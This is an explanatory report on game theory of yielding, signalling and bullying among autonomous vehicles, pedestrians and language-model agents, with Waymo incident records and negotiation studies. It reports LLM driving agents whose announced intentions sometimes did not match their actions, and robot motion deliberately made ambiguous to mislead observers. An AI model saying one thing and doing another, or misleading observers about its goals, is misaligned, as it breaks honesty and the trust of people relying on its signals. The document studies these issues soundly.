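If the ego vehicle can send one message to the driver behind, the driver can safely believe "I'll wait". A vehicle about to move over wouldn't send it, because the driver would then hold speed and they would collide. "I'm moving over" is less convincing, because the ego vehicle wants the driver to yield whatever it plans to do. Yielding raises the ego vehicle's reward from −8 to 3 if it moves over and from 1 to 2 if it waits. The driver has the same reason to answer "I'm not slowing down", so these messages don't settle who gives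 way.

Even so, "I'm moving over" can work if both sides treat the first message as settling who goes first. If the driver believes it and yields, the ego vehicle does best by moving over, as it said it would. Without a way to settle who goes first, the two sides randomised, earned 1.9 each on average and occasionally crashed. If they always agree and each goes first half the time, they average 2 each and never crash.

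Messages are most useful when both sides want the same thing. For example, the driver of a parked truck who can see whether a car is coming gains nothing by giving a false warning to someone about to overtake. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the listener should ignore the message. In the many encounters between these extremes, messages are more useful if the listener can check them or will meet the sender again.

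### Language models that drive and talk

*Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which language models control vehicles and send one another messages in English. Every half-second, each model receives a written description of what its vehicle can see, along with any messages from nearby vehicles. It then picks a command, such as slowing down or changing lanes, and writes a message. In three scenarios, one vehicle can see a danger that another can't, and in three others, the vehicles' plans conflict and they have to negotiate.

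The models learn through debriefing. After a failed run, one model proposes a strategy for everyone, the others comment on it, and each writes notes that are added to its prompt in later runs. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with untrained models and with models that reflected alone on their mistakes. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that reached their destinations in time without a collision.

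| Scenario | Untrained, silent | Untrained, talking | Reflecting alone, silent | Reflecting alone, talking | Joint debriefing, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden danger: overtaking | 0 | 4 | 0 | 34 | 94 |
| Hidden danger: red light | 7 | 39 | 6 | 48 | 93 |
| Hidden danger: left turn | 7 | 14 | 23 | 48 | 92 |
| Negotiation: overtaking | 7 | 12 | 37 | 43 | 96 |
| Negotiation: highway merge | 0 | 33 | 84 | 80 | 93 |
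| Negotiation: highway exit | 66 | 47 | 67 | 46 | 81 |

The untrained models could talk to each other, but they often didn't send the information the others needed, and sometimes a model received a sensible message but didn't drive accordingly. They were based on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date, so current models may need less practice.

Messages clearly matter when one vehicle can see a danger hidden from another. No method without messages got more than 36% of vehicles through any of those scenarios, since reflection can't reveal a car behind a truck. The case for messages is weaker when vehicles have to negotiate. At the highway exit, every method that the team tested both with and without messages did better without them. In the merge, messages helped the untrained models, but models that had reflected alone did about equally well without them. The team never tested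 joint debriefing without messages, so perhaps much of its success came from agreeing beforehand on who goes first. Results for the highway exit varied widely among the three training runs.

After debriefing, the models tended to settle on short messages such as "hold" and "go", because they had trouble interpreting one another's longer ones. They took about ten seconds to make each half-second decision, which is too slow for real driving. A much smaller model trained to copy them took between 0.14 and 0.45 seconds per decision, with success rates between 83% and 100% across all six scenarios.

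All these vehicles were trying to maximise their group's total reward, so none had a reason to lie. The experiments are therefore a good test of whether language models can understand one another, but they can't show whether a driver should believe a message from a stranger's car.

An agent may also announce one thing and do another without intending to deceive. In one method that Cui and colleagues tested, the models corrected their past commands and messages after each run and later looked up similar cases. Their messages didn't always match what they then did, probably because the method revised the messages without testing how others would respond to them. The same model produced the command and the message at the same moment, but nothing required them to match.

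Cui and colleagues describe this mismatch but don't measure how often it happened, and the ego vehicle's best choice depends on that rate. If the driver behind tells the ego vehicle to go ahead and keeps such promises with probability q, moving over is worth 3q − 8(1 − q) and waiting is worth 2q + (1 − q). Moving over is better only if q is above 0.9, so the ego vehicle should wait even if the driver keeps four promises out of five. A useful test for a language-model agent would therefore compare each announcement with the next action, especially when the agent could gain by acting differently from what it announced.

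### Does being easy to read help a rival?

A legible machine reveals its goal to everyone watching, including people who want to reach it first. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) extended the same mathematics to deception, where the robot tries to make the observer infer the wrong goal. Hiding a goal can add as little distance as showing it. In the two-goal example, a robot that goes straight up to (0, 2) before turning keeps the observer's estimate at 50% for each goal until it is halfway up, and its path is less than 3% longer than the direct one.

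Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a planner that can be adjusted to make a robot's motion anything from deliberately ambiguous to highly legible, described in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*. They suggest that ambiguity may be useful against an adversary, and efficiency when time is short. They tested the planner only in simulation, with a formula in place of a human observer, so it isn't clear how well the ambiguous paths would fool a person, though the tea study suggests that misleading motion makes people wait longer before they act.

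A vehicle usually shouldn't hide its next move, because both sides lose if they collide. In the merge game, the ego vehicle benefits when the other driver can see that it is committed to moving over, but it is hurt by revealing that it would back down under pressure. Similarly, a negotiator can help the other side plan by saying that a decision will come by Friday, but revealing its reservation value, the worst deal it should accept, gives them a reason to offer exactly that.

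A car can't always show what it is about to do without also showing how it reacts to people. If it brakes early and visibly for every pedestrian, its next move is clear, but everyone on the pavement also learns that they can step out in front of it.

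## Do people take advantage of machines that always give way?

A pedestrian who knows that a car will stop has no reason to wait for it. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used the game of chicken to work out where this might lead. On most streets today, pedestrians who have the right of way still let cars go first, because they would be hurt far worse in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car has no driver who might be drunk, and its developers program it to obey the law, so anyone can step out in front of it if it has room to brake.

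In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary of his argument, Millard-Ball imagines city centres in 2050 gridlocked by people who cross wherever they like. Self-driving cars might add to the congestion by cutting in front of one another, since the car behind will always brake. He presents this as one possible outcome, and in HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?* he calls the model "certainly not a prediction".

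### The odds that make waiting worthwhile

Suppose that yielding delays either side by 1 second, and that a crash is as bad for each side as losing U seconds. If the other side refuses to yield with probability q, a side that refuses loses the equivalent of q × U seconds on average, while a side that yields always loses 1 second. These losses are equal when q = 1/U, so in the mixed equilibrium each side refuses with probability 1/U. If U is 100, each side refuses 1% of the time, and both refuse and crash in one encounter in 10,000. If U is 3, each side refuses a third of the time, and they crash in one encounter in nine.

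The same calculation gives Millard-Ball's result. If the car never refuses to give way, q is zero, so the pedestrian saves a second by stepping out and risks nothing. But for a pedestrian who considers a crash as bad as losing a million seconds (about 12 days), waiting is the better choice if the car refuses slightly more than once in a million encounters.

Human drivers can also create this small risk. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out that the argument assumes pedestrians can tell which cars are self-driving. Suppose they can't, and human drivers fail to stop one time in a thousand. With U at a million seconds, stepping out is worthwhile only if more than 99.9% of cars are self-driving. But many self-driving cars have conspicuous roof sensors that pedestrians could recognize.

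### Chicken in several steps

In a real encounter, each side can watch what the other does and change its mind. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a model called Sequential Chicken that allows for this. It divides the car's path and the pedestrian's path into boxes. On each turn, both sides choose at the same moment whether to go slow, which moves them one box, or fast, which moves them two. If the car is y boxes from the point where the paths cross and the pedestrian is x boxes from it, the value v(y, x, t) of the game at turn t is the equilibrium value of this smaller game:

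| | Pedestrian goes slow | Pedestrian goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes slow** | v(y−1, x−1, t+1) | v(y−1, x−2, t+1) |
| **Car goes fast** | v(y−2, x−1, t+1) | v(y−2, x−2, t+1) |

Each v is a pair of expected rewards, one for each side, measured in seconds. The calculation starts at the end, where each side loses U if they crash, and works backwards one turn at a time.

In a simplified version, if only one side slows down, it loses 1 second and the contest ends. If both slow down or both go fast, they remain on course to collide and play again one turn closer, or crash if this was the last turn. If playing again would lose each side L seconds on average, then in equilibrium each slows down with probability (L − 1) / (2L − 1) and expects to lose L² / (2L − 1) seconds from the current turn onward. On the last turn, L equals U, the loss from a crash. L is smaller on earlier turns because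 one side will probably yield before a crash.

| Turns left | Chance of slowing down if U = 3 | Chance of slowing down if U = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0% | 7% |
| 7 | 0% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 46% |
| 3 | 16% | 49% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% |

The chance of yielding rises towards a half as the two sides get closer, but neither side is ever certain to yield. Soni and Fox see this chance of refusal as the credible threat that keeps a car from freezing. The table also shows how researchers can estimate U from behaviour, since people who fear a crash more start slowing down further away.

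### Twenty-seven pedestrians and a real vehicle

The vehicle in the experiment carried one passenger and moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, about a seventh of normal walking speed. Pedestrians had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by a factor of about 3.5. Every half-second, the vehicle's software calculated whether the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to collide. If they were, it chose full or half speed at random, with the probabilities given by the model for U = 100.

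The researchers hid pedestrians from the vehicle's ordinary obstacle detection, which would otherwise have interfered. For safety, the passenger held down a switch and could cut the power by releasing it. The researchers told participants that an emergency stop would count as their death and a failed crossing.

The 27 participants made 20 crossings each. Of the 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were conflicts in which neither side was clearly going to arrive first. Pedestrians eventually went first in 57% of these and slowed down immediately in 26%. The vehicle didn't hit anyone, but the passenger made three emergency stops. All the participants involved said they had been deliberately testing the passenger's reactions and wouldn't have been so aggressive without the switch.

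The model fitted people's behaviour well until the last metre. The chance that a pedestrian had yielded rose from about zero at 4 m to nearly one at the crossing point. Within the last metre, the model predicts that people yield about half the time, but they almost always yielded.

However, the 57% is a poor measure of how well the threat worked. When a pedestrian won, the experimenter started the vehicle closer for the next crossing, and when the pedestrian lost, the vehicle started further back. This produced more close contests, but it also pushed the results towards an even split. The experiment didn't include a vehicle that always yielded, so it can't show how much time the threat saved.

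The model fit best when it treated a crash as being only as bad as losing 3 seconds, although Soni and Fox expect people to value avoiding a real traffic collision at around millions of seconds. A bump at 0.2 m/s is unlikely to hurt anyone, and participants knew the passenger could stop the vehicle. But earlier virtual-reality studies, which allowed simulated collisions, also found low values. Soni and Fox suggest people were partly avoiding the discomfort of having a vehicle so close. The model can't distinguish this discomfort from the harm of a collision, because it applies the same penalty whenever the person and the vehicle are both in the crossing zone.

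The estimate also assumes the same crash penalty for both sides, but the vehicle's was 100 seconds. In the one-shot game, a pedestrian with a crash penalty of 3 seconds should never yield to a car that refuses to yield only 1% of the time. The 3-second figure therefore describes where people slowed down better than it measures how much they wanted to avoid the vehicle.

### Bullying a car on a bridge

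People may become more aggressive once they learn that a car always backs down. Cooper, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) with an online game in which a person and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way. Players played 20 rounds, earning 13 cents for crossing, minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

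In the control group, the self-driving car reversed off the bridge whenever the person drove onto it. Of the 18 people in this group, 16 forced the car back when it had the right of way, and all 16 did so more than once. One player called the car "completely submissive". Only 32% of the group described their driving as fair, so most seem to have known they were taking advantage.

The other 37 people faced a car that followed the same rules until someone bullied it, then punished that person in the next round. To calculate the punishment, the researchers adapted the leader-follower game. The car chooses its policy π_A to

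maximise V_A(π_A, M(π_A)), subject to V_B(π_A, M(π_A)) ≤ θ

where M(π_A) is the driver's best response to that policy, V_A and V_B are the expected rewards of the car and the driver, and θ is a limit on the driver's reward. Without the limit, the best policy is for the car to become the bully and always take the bridge first. With θ at 2 cents, the car drives onto the bridge, blocks it for 18 seconds and then crosses. Blocking it forever would be an even harsher punishment, but the car would never get across either.

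In this group, 17 of the 31 people who bullied the car did it again, compared with all 16 in the control group (p = 0.0016). Most stopped after a few rounds. One player said the car's slow driving in the next round quickly wiped out the gain. The car also honked when bullied and throughout the punishment, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the delay alone. Cooper and colleagues observed that without the horn, players didn't understand why the car was driving slowly.

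The punishment worked because the same person met the same car again straight away. On a real road, the next driver would usually be someone else, who had done nothing wrong. The method also needs a bridge or something like it, because a car can't hold up a pedestrian who has already crossed in front of it.

### Do people treat machines as they treat people?

The bridge players might have bullied a human driver who always backed down, but the study didn't include one. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treated human and AI partners in several short games played for money. Each participant played once, either with another person or with an AI that cooperated as often as people had.

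In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or pass the decision to the second. The second can then choose 70 points each, or 100 points for themselves and nothing for the first player. When the first player was human, 75% of second players chose to share, compared with 34% when it was an AI. The table shows how often people chose the cooperative option in each game.

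| Game | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Reciprocity, last move | 43% | 22% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

In the Trust game, 83% of second players expected the AI to cooperate and 79% expected the same of a person, so people didn't distrust the AI. They also weren't simply trying to beat it. In Stag Hunt, betraying a cooperative partner leaves the partner with nothing but also earns the betrayer less than cooperating would. Few people did this to either kind of partner, and the difference between the cooperation rates, 86% and 80%, wasn't statistically significant.

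The Reciprocity game lets one player do the other a clear favour. People exploited the AI's favour more often than a person's and felt less guilty about it. Karpus and colleagues also repeated the Trust and Chicken games with different descriptions of the AI. People still exploited it in the Trust game, but the effect in Chicken was weaker. The weaker effect matters for cars because Chicken is the closest of these games to an encounter in traffic.

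The effect also varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), 600 people in Japan played the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust game, 66% of second players shared with a person and 56% shared with an AI, a much smaller gap than in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated about equally often with both, at 41% and 42%. Japanese players who exploited an AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 out of 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

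The evidence shows only that exploitation of cooperative AI is weaker in Japan, although the researchers conclude that it is absent there. If the small gap they observed were real, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. They finished collecting data by August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so people's attitudes in both countries may have changed since.

### Games with language models

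In most of these earlier games, no one lost money when a player exploited the AI, although in one version the AI was earning money for an institution. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of real people, who received the payoffs. The 2,905 players still treated ChatGPT worse than they treated a person who made their own decisions. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 56% to 49%, and the share of first players who trusted their partner in the Trust game fell from 74% to 62%.

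The gaps were smaller than the largest ones in the American study, and exploitation doesn't fully explain them. People also cooperated less with the AI than with humans in Stag Hunt, 70% compared with 76%, even though betraying a cooperative partner gained them nothing. Unlike Karpus's players, they expected less kindness from the AI, so some were probably protecting themselves. When players didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards people.

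The gap may also disappear once people can talk to the AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, most with GPT-5.2 and some with another person. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Partner and communication | Participants' cooperation |
|---|---|
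| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, a chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, a chat before every round | about 77% |

The eight-point gap between the last two rows was only marginally significant, and it was no longer significant in the last three games. People also had up to two minutes to chat with the model, to allow for its slower replies, but only 40 seconds with another person. The study didn't include pairs of people who couldn't chat, so it can't show whether people treated GPT-5.2 worse than a person when they couldn't chat.

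GPT-5.2 didn't always give way. It nearly always began by cooperating and rarely betrayed its partner first, but it usually retaliated when betrayed and then refused to cooperate for longer than people did. A player who betrayed a cooperative partner gained 7 points in that round. If both then stopped cooperating, each lost 13 points in every later round compared with continued cooperation. With an 80% chance of another round after each one, four more rounds would follow on average, so the player would gain 7 points at first but lose an expected 52 later. Against a partner that never cooperates again after a betrayal, betraying raises a player's expected total only if the chance of another round is below 35%.

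This deterrent hardly applies at a crossing, because a pedestrian is unlikely to meet the same car again, let alone one that recognises them. It could work for a language-model agent that deals repeatedly with the same customers and remembers them. If the agent doesn't remember earlier conversations, a customer who has found a way to get a discount can use it again the next day.

### Should a car keep a small threat?

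If a car always yields, people may step out in front of it whenever they like. But if it sometimes keeps going, it may hit someone who wasn't trying to take advantage. Suppose a fleet has ten million encounters with pedestrians a day and keeps going in one of every million. If one pedestrian in a hundred hasn't noticed the car, the fleet will hit someone about every ten days. The victims are likely to be small children, blind people or people looking at their phones, while people who step out deliberately are watching the car and can jump back.

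Human drivers already pose a similar, probably larger risk. But most of them don't intend to hit anyone, whereas a company would be choosing to program the refusals. The car could bluff by driving as if it won't stop and then always stopping in time. But people would eventually test the bluff, as the participants who provoked emergency stops did, and it would no longer work.

Soni and Fox propose a milder threat, in which the car comes uncomfortably close to people without touching them. This penalty has to be much more frequent to work. If people mind the discomfort as much as a 3-second delay, and waiting for the car delays them by 1 second, the car has to impose it in more than a third of encounters. Some people who did nothing wrong would be frightened, but that is much better than being hit. The method also suits only slow machines. Braking hard at 5 m/s², a delivery robot moving at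 1 m/s stops within 10 cm, while a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 m, not counting any delay before braking.

The law can deter people from taking advantage of a self-driving car without the car threatening anyone. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled cyclists who ride across a pedestrian crossing because they know a self-driving car will stop. When the model added a fine and took away the cyclist's priority, the cyclist waited and the car went first. The fine cut the cyclist's reward for riding in front of a stopping car from 20 to 5, and the new rules raised the reward for waiting when the car also stopped from 3 to 15. Without that second change, riding across would still have had the higher reward, so the fine would have had to be larger.

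Michieli and Badia also assumed that every offender would be fined, but in principle a fine can work even if the police catch few people. If the fine equals two hours' pay, or 7,200 seconds of work, waiting for one second is the better choice as long as the police catch more than one offender in 7,200. In practice, people may ignore such a small chance. Self-driving cars could provide evidence from their cameras, but the police would probably need face recognition to identify pedestrians, and saving drivers a few seconds doesn't seem to justify monitoring everyone who crosses a road.

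Millard-Ball suggests two ways to change the streets themselves. Cities could keep traffic moving by putting up fences, removing crossings and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly, or they could give more streets to pedestrians and have cars drop passengers off at the edge of busy areas. The choice depends partly on whether pedestrians are doing anything wrong. The players on the bridge took a right of way that belonged to the car, but pedestrians at a marked crossing often have the right of way already, and many wait only because they fear the driver won't stop.

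## What have robotaxis shown on public roads?

Robotaxis are driverless cars that carry paying passengers, and people who share the streets with them every day can learn how they drive. Much of the public evidence about them comes from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, which had 4,488 cars by November 2026. Some of its cars have blocked the road when they should have moved or kept driving when they should have waited.

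### A fleet that stopped to ask

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, then waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level and the remote staff fell behind.

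A small overload can cause long delays. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 19 a minute, cars wait only briefly. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. This may be why the same procedure had worked in smaller power cuts.

The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, uses Waymo's data to report nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Wang's description is more plausible, because 1,500 separate cars would have been about half of Waymo's national fleet. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one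 at the substation.

This may partly have been the freezing robot problem. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program these cars to stop when they are unsure. One passenger told The Drive that so many people were crossing that the car "just didn't know what to do". The passenger was only guessing, but the description fits a planner that rates every move as unsafe. Waymo's explanation points to a second problem, which the experiments with single robots in crowds couldn't have shown. Its cars could get moving again by requesting help from a person, but this failed because too many of them needed help at the same time.

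Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days. It promised to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". Earlier in 2025, one of its managers had told The Wall Street Journal that the company was trying to make its cars more assertive so that they could cope with San Francisco's busy streets.

San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion, citing the power cut and arguing that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The state's Public Utilities Commission approved the expansion anyway in August 2026. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, Huneycutt (2026) explained that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), not the commission, decides whether the cars can drive safely. The commission had, however, asked Waymo how it would protect passengers during major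 disruptions.

### People who block the cars on purpose

In 2023, activists in San Francisco repeatedly immobilised robotaxis as a protest by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The trick exploits the car's caution but has little to do with forecasting, because the car stays put however well it predicts what people will do next. California treats interference mainly as a danger to passengers, and Huneycutt lists "hostile individuals" among the things a robotaxi company must plan for.

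The protests reveal little about Millard-Ball's worry that ordinary pedestrians will cross whenever they like. Waymo's safety chief told The Robot Report that its cars have "twelve times fewer" injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do, but that could be true even if pedestrians stepped out constantly, because there is no crash to report when a car brakes in time. To test the worry, researchers would need to know how often pedestrians make the cars brake, and whether this rises as a neighbourhood gets used to robotaxis.

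### A wrong guess about school buses

The clearest public case of a car misjudging its effect on others involves school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on while the arm was still out.

Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software includes features that keep the car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused no such trouble until Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was delaying the bus and moved off to get out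 of its way.

The car's software wrongly treated the bus as if it were standing still in response to the car. The bus was stopped because children were getting on or off, and it would have stayed there whatever the car did. Tang and colleagues warned about a similar mistake, in which a planner treats something with another cause as a response to its own move. But Waymo hasn't said whether its predictor went wrong for the same reason.

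Waymo rolled out the faulty software widely in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and linked 12 citations, but no collisions, to the fault. Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes, and Topka, who runs NHTSA's defect investigations, raised that figure with Waymo. Five of the passes came after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report.

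Waymo's main remedy was to stop its cars from putting clearing the way for other vehicles above staying still for a school bus with its stop arm out. This is safer than relying on a better forecast, because the car stays put even if the forecast is wrong again. Isele's merging planner works on a similar principle. The school-bus rule is easy to write, though, because the law specifies exactly what to do, while no law determines whether the driver behind will make room in a merge.

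### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's freeway problems began with roadworks. On two days in April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. One passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge of several lanes.

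NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" not recognising the construction zone. If the software doesn't recognise the cones, it treats a closed lane as an unusually empty one. A car may also recognise the cones and drive through anyway because its software rates nearby traffic as more dangerous, and that rating could come from a poor forecast of what the other drivers will do. Because of the "and/or", we can't tell how many of the cars made each mistake.

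Waymo took its cars off freeways, recalled 3,871 of them and updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo then counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, none involving a collision.

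On 6 November, a Waymo car also tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold everyone back. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks when he first encountered one, but he understood that he should stay behind. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, an officer then swerved in front of the car to slow it down. The officer had a much better reason than the players on the one-lane bridge, but like them could force the car to yield.

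The Waymo car needed to recognize the police car's weaving as an instruction. A better forecast of the police car's path wouldn't have helped, and might even have let the Waymo car find a way around it.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets. It continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To resume driverless freeway driving in California, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

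On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 cars, as reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One was for the closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November the only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways. The other was for intersections where a person directs traffic. The cars stopped when an officer signalled but sometimes moved off too soon, as they had at the school buses. Waymo had fixed the intersection fault before it filed the recall.

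California has begun to give robotaxis some instructions they don't have to interpret. Under rules described by Sierra Daily News, emergency officials can send companies a temporary no-entry zone, and any robotaxi already inside must leave. This should work well at a large fire, but it won't help a robotaxi understand an officer's hand signals in the road.

### Would better predictions of reactions have helped?

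Most of these failures had little to do with predicting other road users' reactions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a May 2026 recall, also in the table, of cars that slowed for flooded lanes but might not stop.

| Failure | What the cars did | What probably went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Waited at dark signals | Too much caution, and too few people to answer requests |
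| School buses | Stopped or slowed, then drove on | Misjudged their own effect on the bus |
| Flooded lanes | Slowed but might not stop | Misjudged the scene or the danger |
| Freeway construction | Drove past signs and between cones | Missed the closure or gave it too little weight |
| Traffic break | Tried to pass the police | Didn't understand an instruction |
| Hand signals | Stopped, then moved off | Didn't keep following an instruction |

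Only the school-bus failure clearly came from a faulty model of how the car affects others, but such errors are probably more common than the table suggests. Driving into a closed lane breaks an obvious rule, often in front of witnesses, whereas usually nobody reports a car that merges too boldly and makes the driver behind brake hard.

The documented causes of the incidents are specific faults in prediction, recognition and priorities, so they don't show that Waymo made its cars too assertive, either. A cautious car that doesn't recognise a closed lane can still drive into it. But a more assertive car has less time to detect that it has misread a situation. Requesting remote help more often is safer for the individual car, but it adds to the queue of requests that brought the fleet to a halt in December. Waymo's June update relied partly on more remote assistance in construction zones. That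 should work when a few cars enter one, but less well if a storm or an earthquake closes many roads at once.

### What crash rates leave out

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. Potter, who reports both figures, doesn't say how many miles they cover. Waymo had driven more than 100 million driverless miles by December 2025. A California State Assembly paper puts Waymo's commercial driving in the state since 2023 at 61.5 million miles.

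A reduction this large is unlikely to be luck. If human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo had five, Waymo's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12, which would still be a reduction of between 88% and 98%. The choice of human drivers for the comparison is a bigger concern, since Waymo produced the figures itself and its cars don't drive everywhere that people do. Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare. Driving in the United States kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so even a fleet that had driven that far would be expected to have only one or two deaths.

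The company also reports to the state every quarter. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* calculates 7.1 collisions per 100,000 completed trips for the last three months of 2025, or roughly 260 collisions in about 3.7 million trips. The rate doesn't show who was at fault, and many entries on severe injuries are redacted in the state's published data.

Crash figures can be good even when robotaxis fail in other ways. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn involved a collision, and a crash rate doesn't count a car that stops in front of an ambulance, even if the patient dies. Calculating a failure rate for closed lanes would also require knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly.

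Outsiders know even less about the stalls. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, or how many remote workers it has for each car. San Francisco said in a filing to the state that its own records "cannot provide a comprehensive view" of how the cars affected emergency services.

Public records contain the least information about what the cars predicted. A video of a robotaxi stopped at a junction looks the same whether the software expected a pedestrian to step out, failed to interpret a signal or was waiting for a remote worker. The school-bus fault is an exception only because Waymo described the faulty calculation in its recall report.

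## Do language-model agents gain from modelling the other side of a negotiation?

Outsiders can't see what a stopped robotaxi expected to happen, but many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers can therefore compare what a negotiating agent believed about its counterpart with the offer it then made. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated car sales in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Their agents usually knew what the other side wanted, but that knowledge rarely got them a better deal.

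### A car sale with ten terms

The buyer and the seller both ran on the same language model. They negotiated over the price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, car model, colour, interior, warranty, servicing and accessories. Each had a private utility, a score for every possible contract x:

U(x) = θ · φ(x)

Here φ(x) lists the contract's features on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ gives the weight the agent puts on each. The researchers drew new weights at random for every negotiation, although the buyer always wanted a lower price and the seller a higher one. They then rescaled the scores so that 0 was an agent's reservation value and 1 was the score of its ideal contract.

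In some negotiations, an agent also received a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The prompt explained how to use the list, for example by conceding a term only in exchange for something else. The team ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions: neither side informed, only the buyer informed, only the seller informed, and both informed.

An informed agent should be able to benefit from this. Suppose a luxury interior adds 0.12 to the buyer's score and takes 0.03 from the seller's, and each $1,000 added to the price moves 0.01 from the buyer to the seller. A seller who knows this can offer the interior for an extra $6,000. The buyer then gains 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06 and the seller gains 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03. If the seller includes the interior for free, the buyer gains 0.12 and the seller loses 0.03. The combined score rises by 0.09 either way,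 but the seller benefits only if it charges for the interior.

The informed sellers in the experiment behaved more like the seller who gives the interior away. The scores below are averages over the negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
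| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

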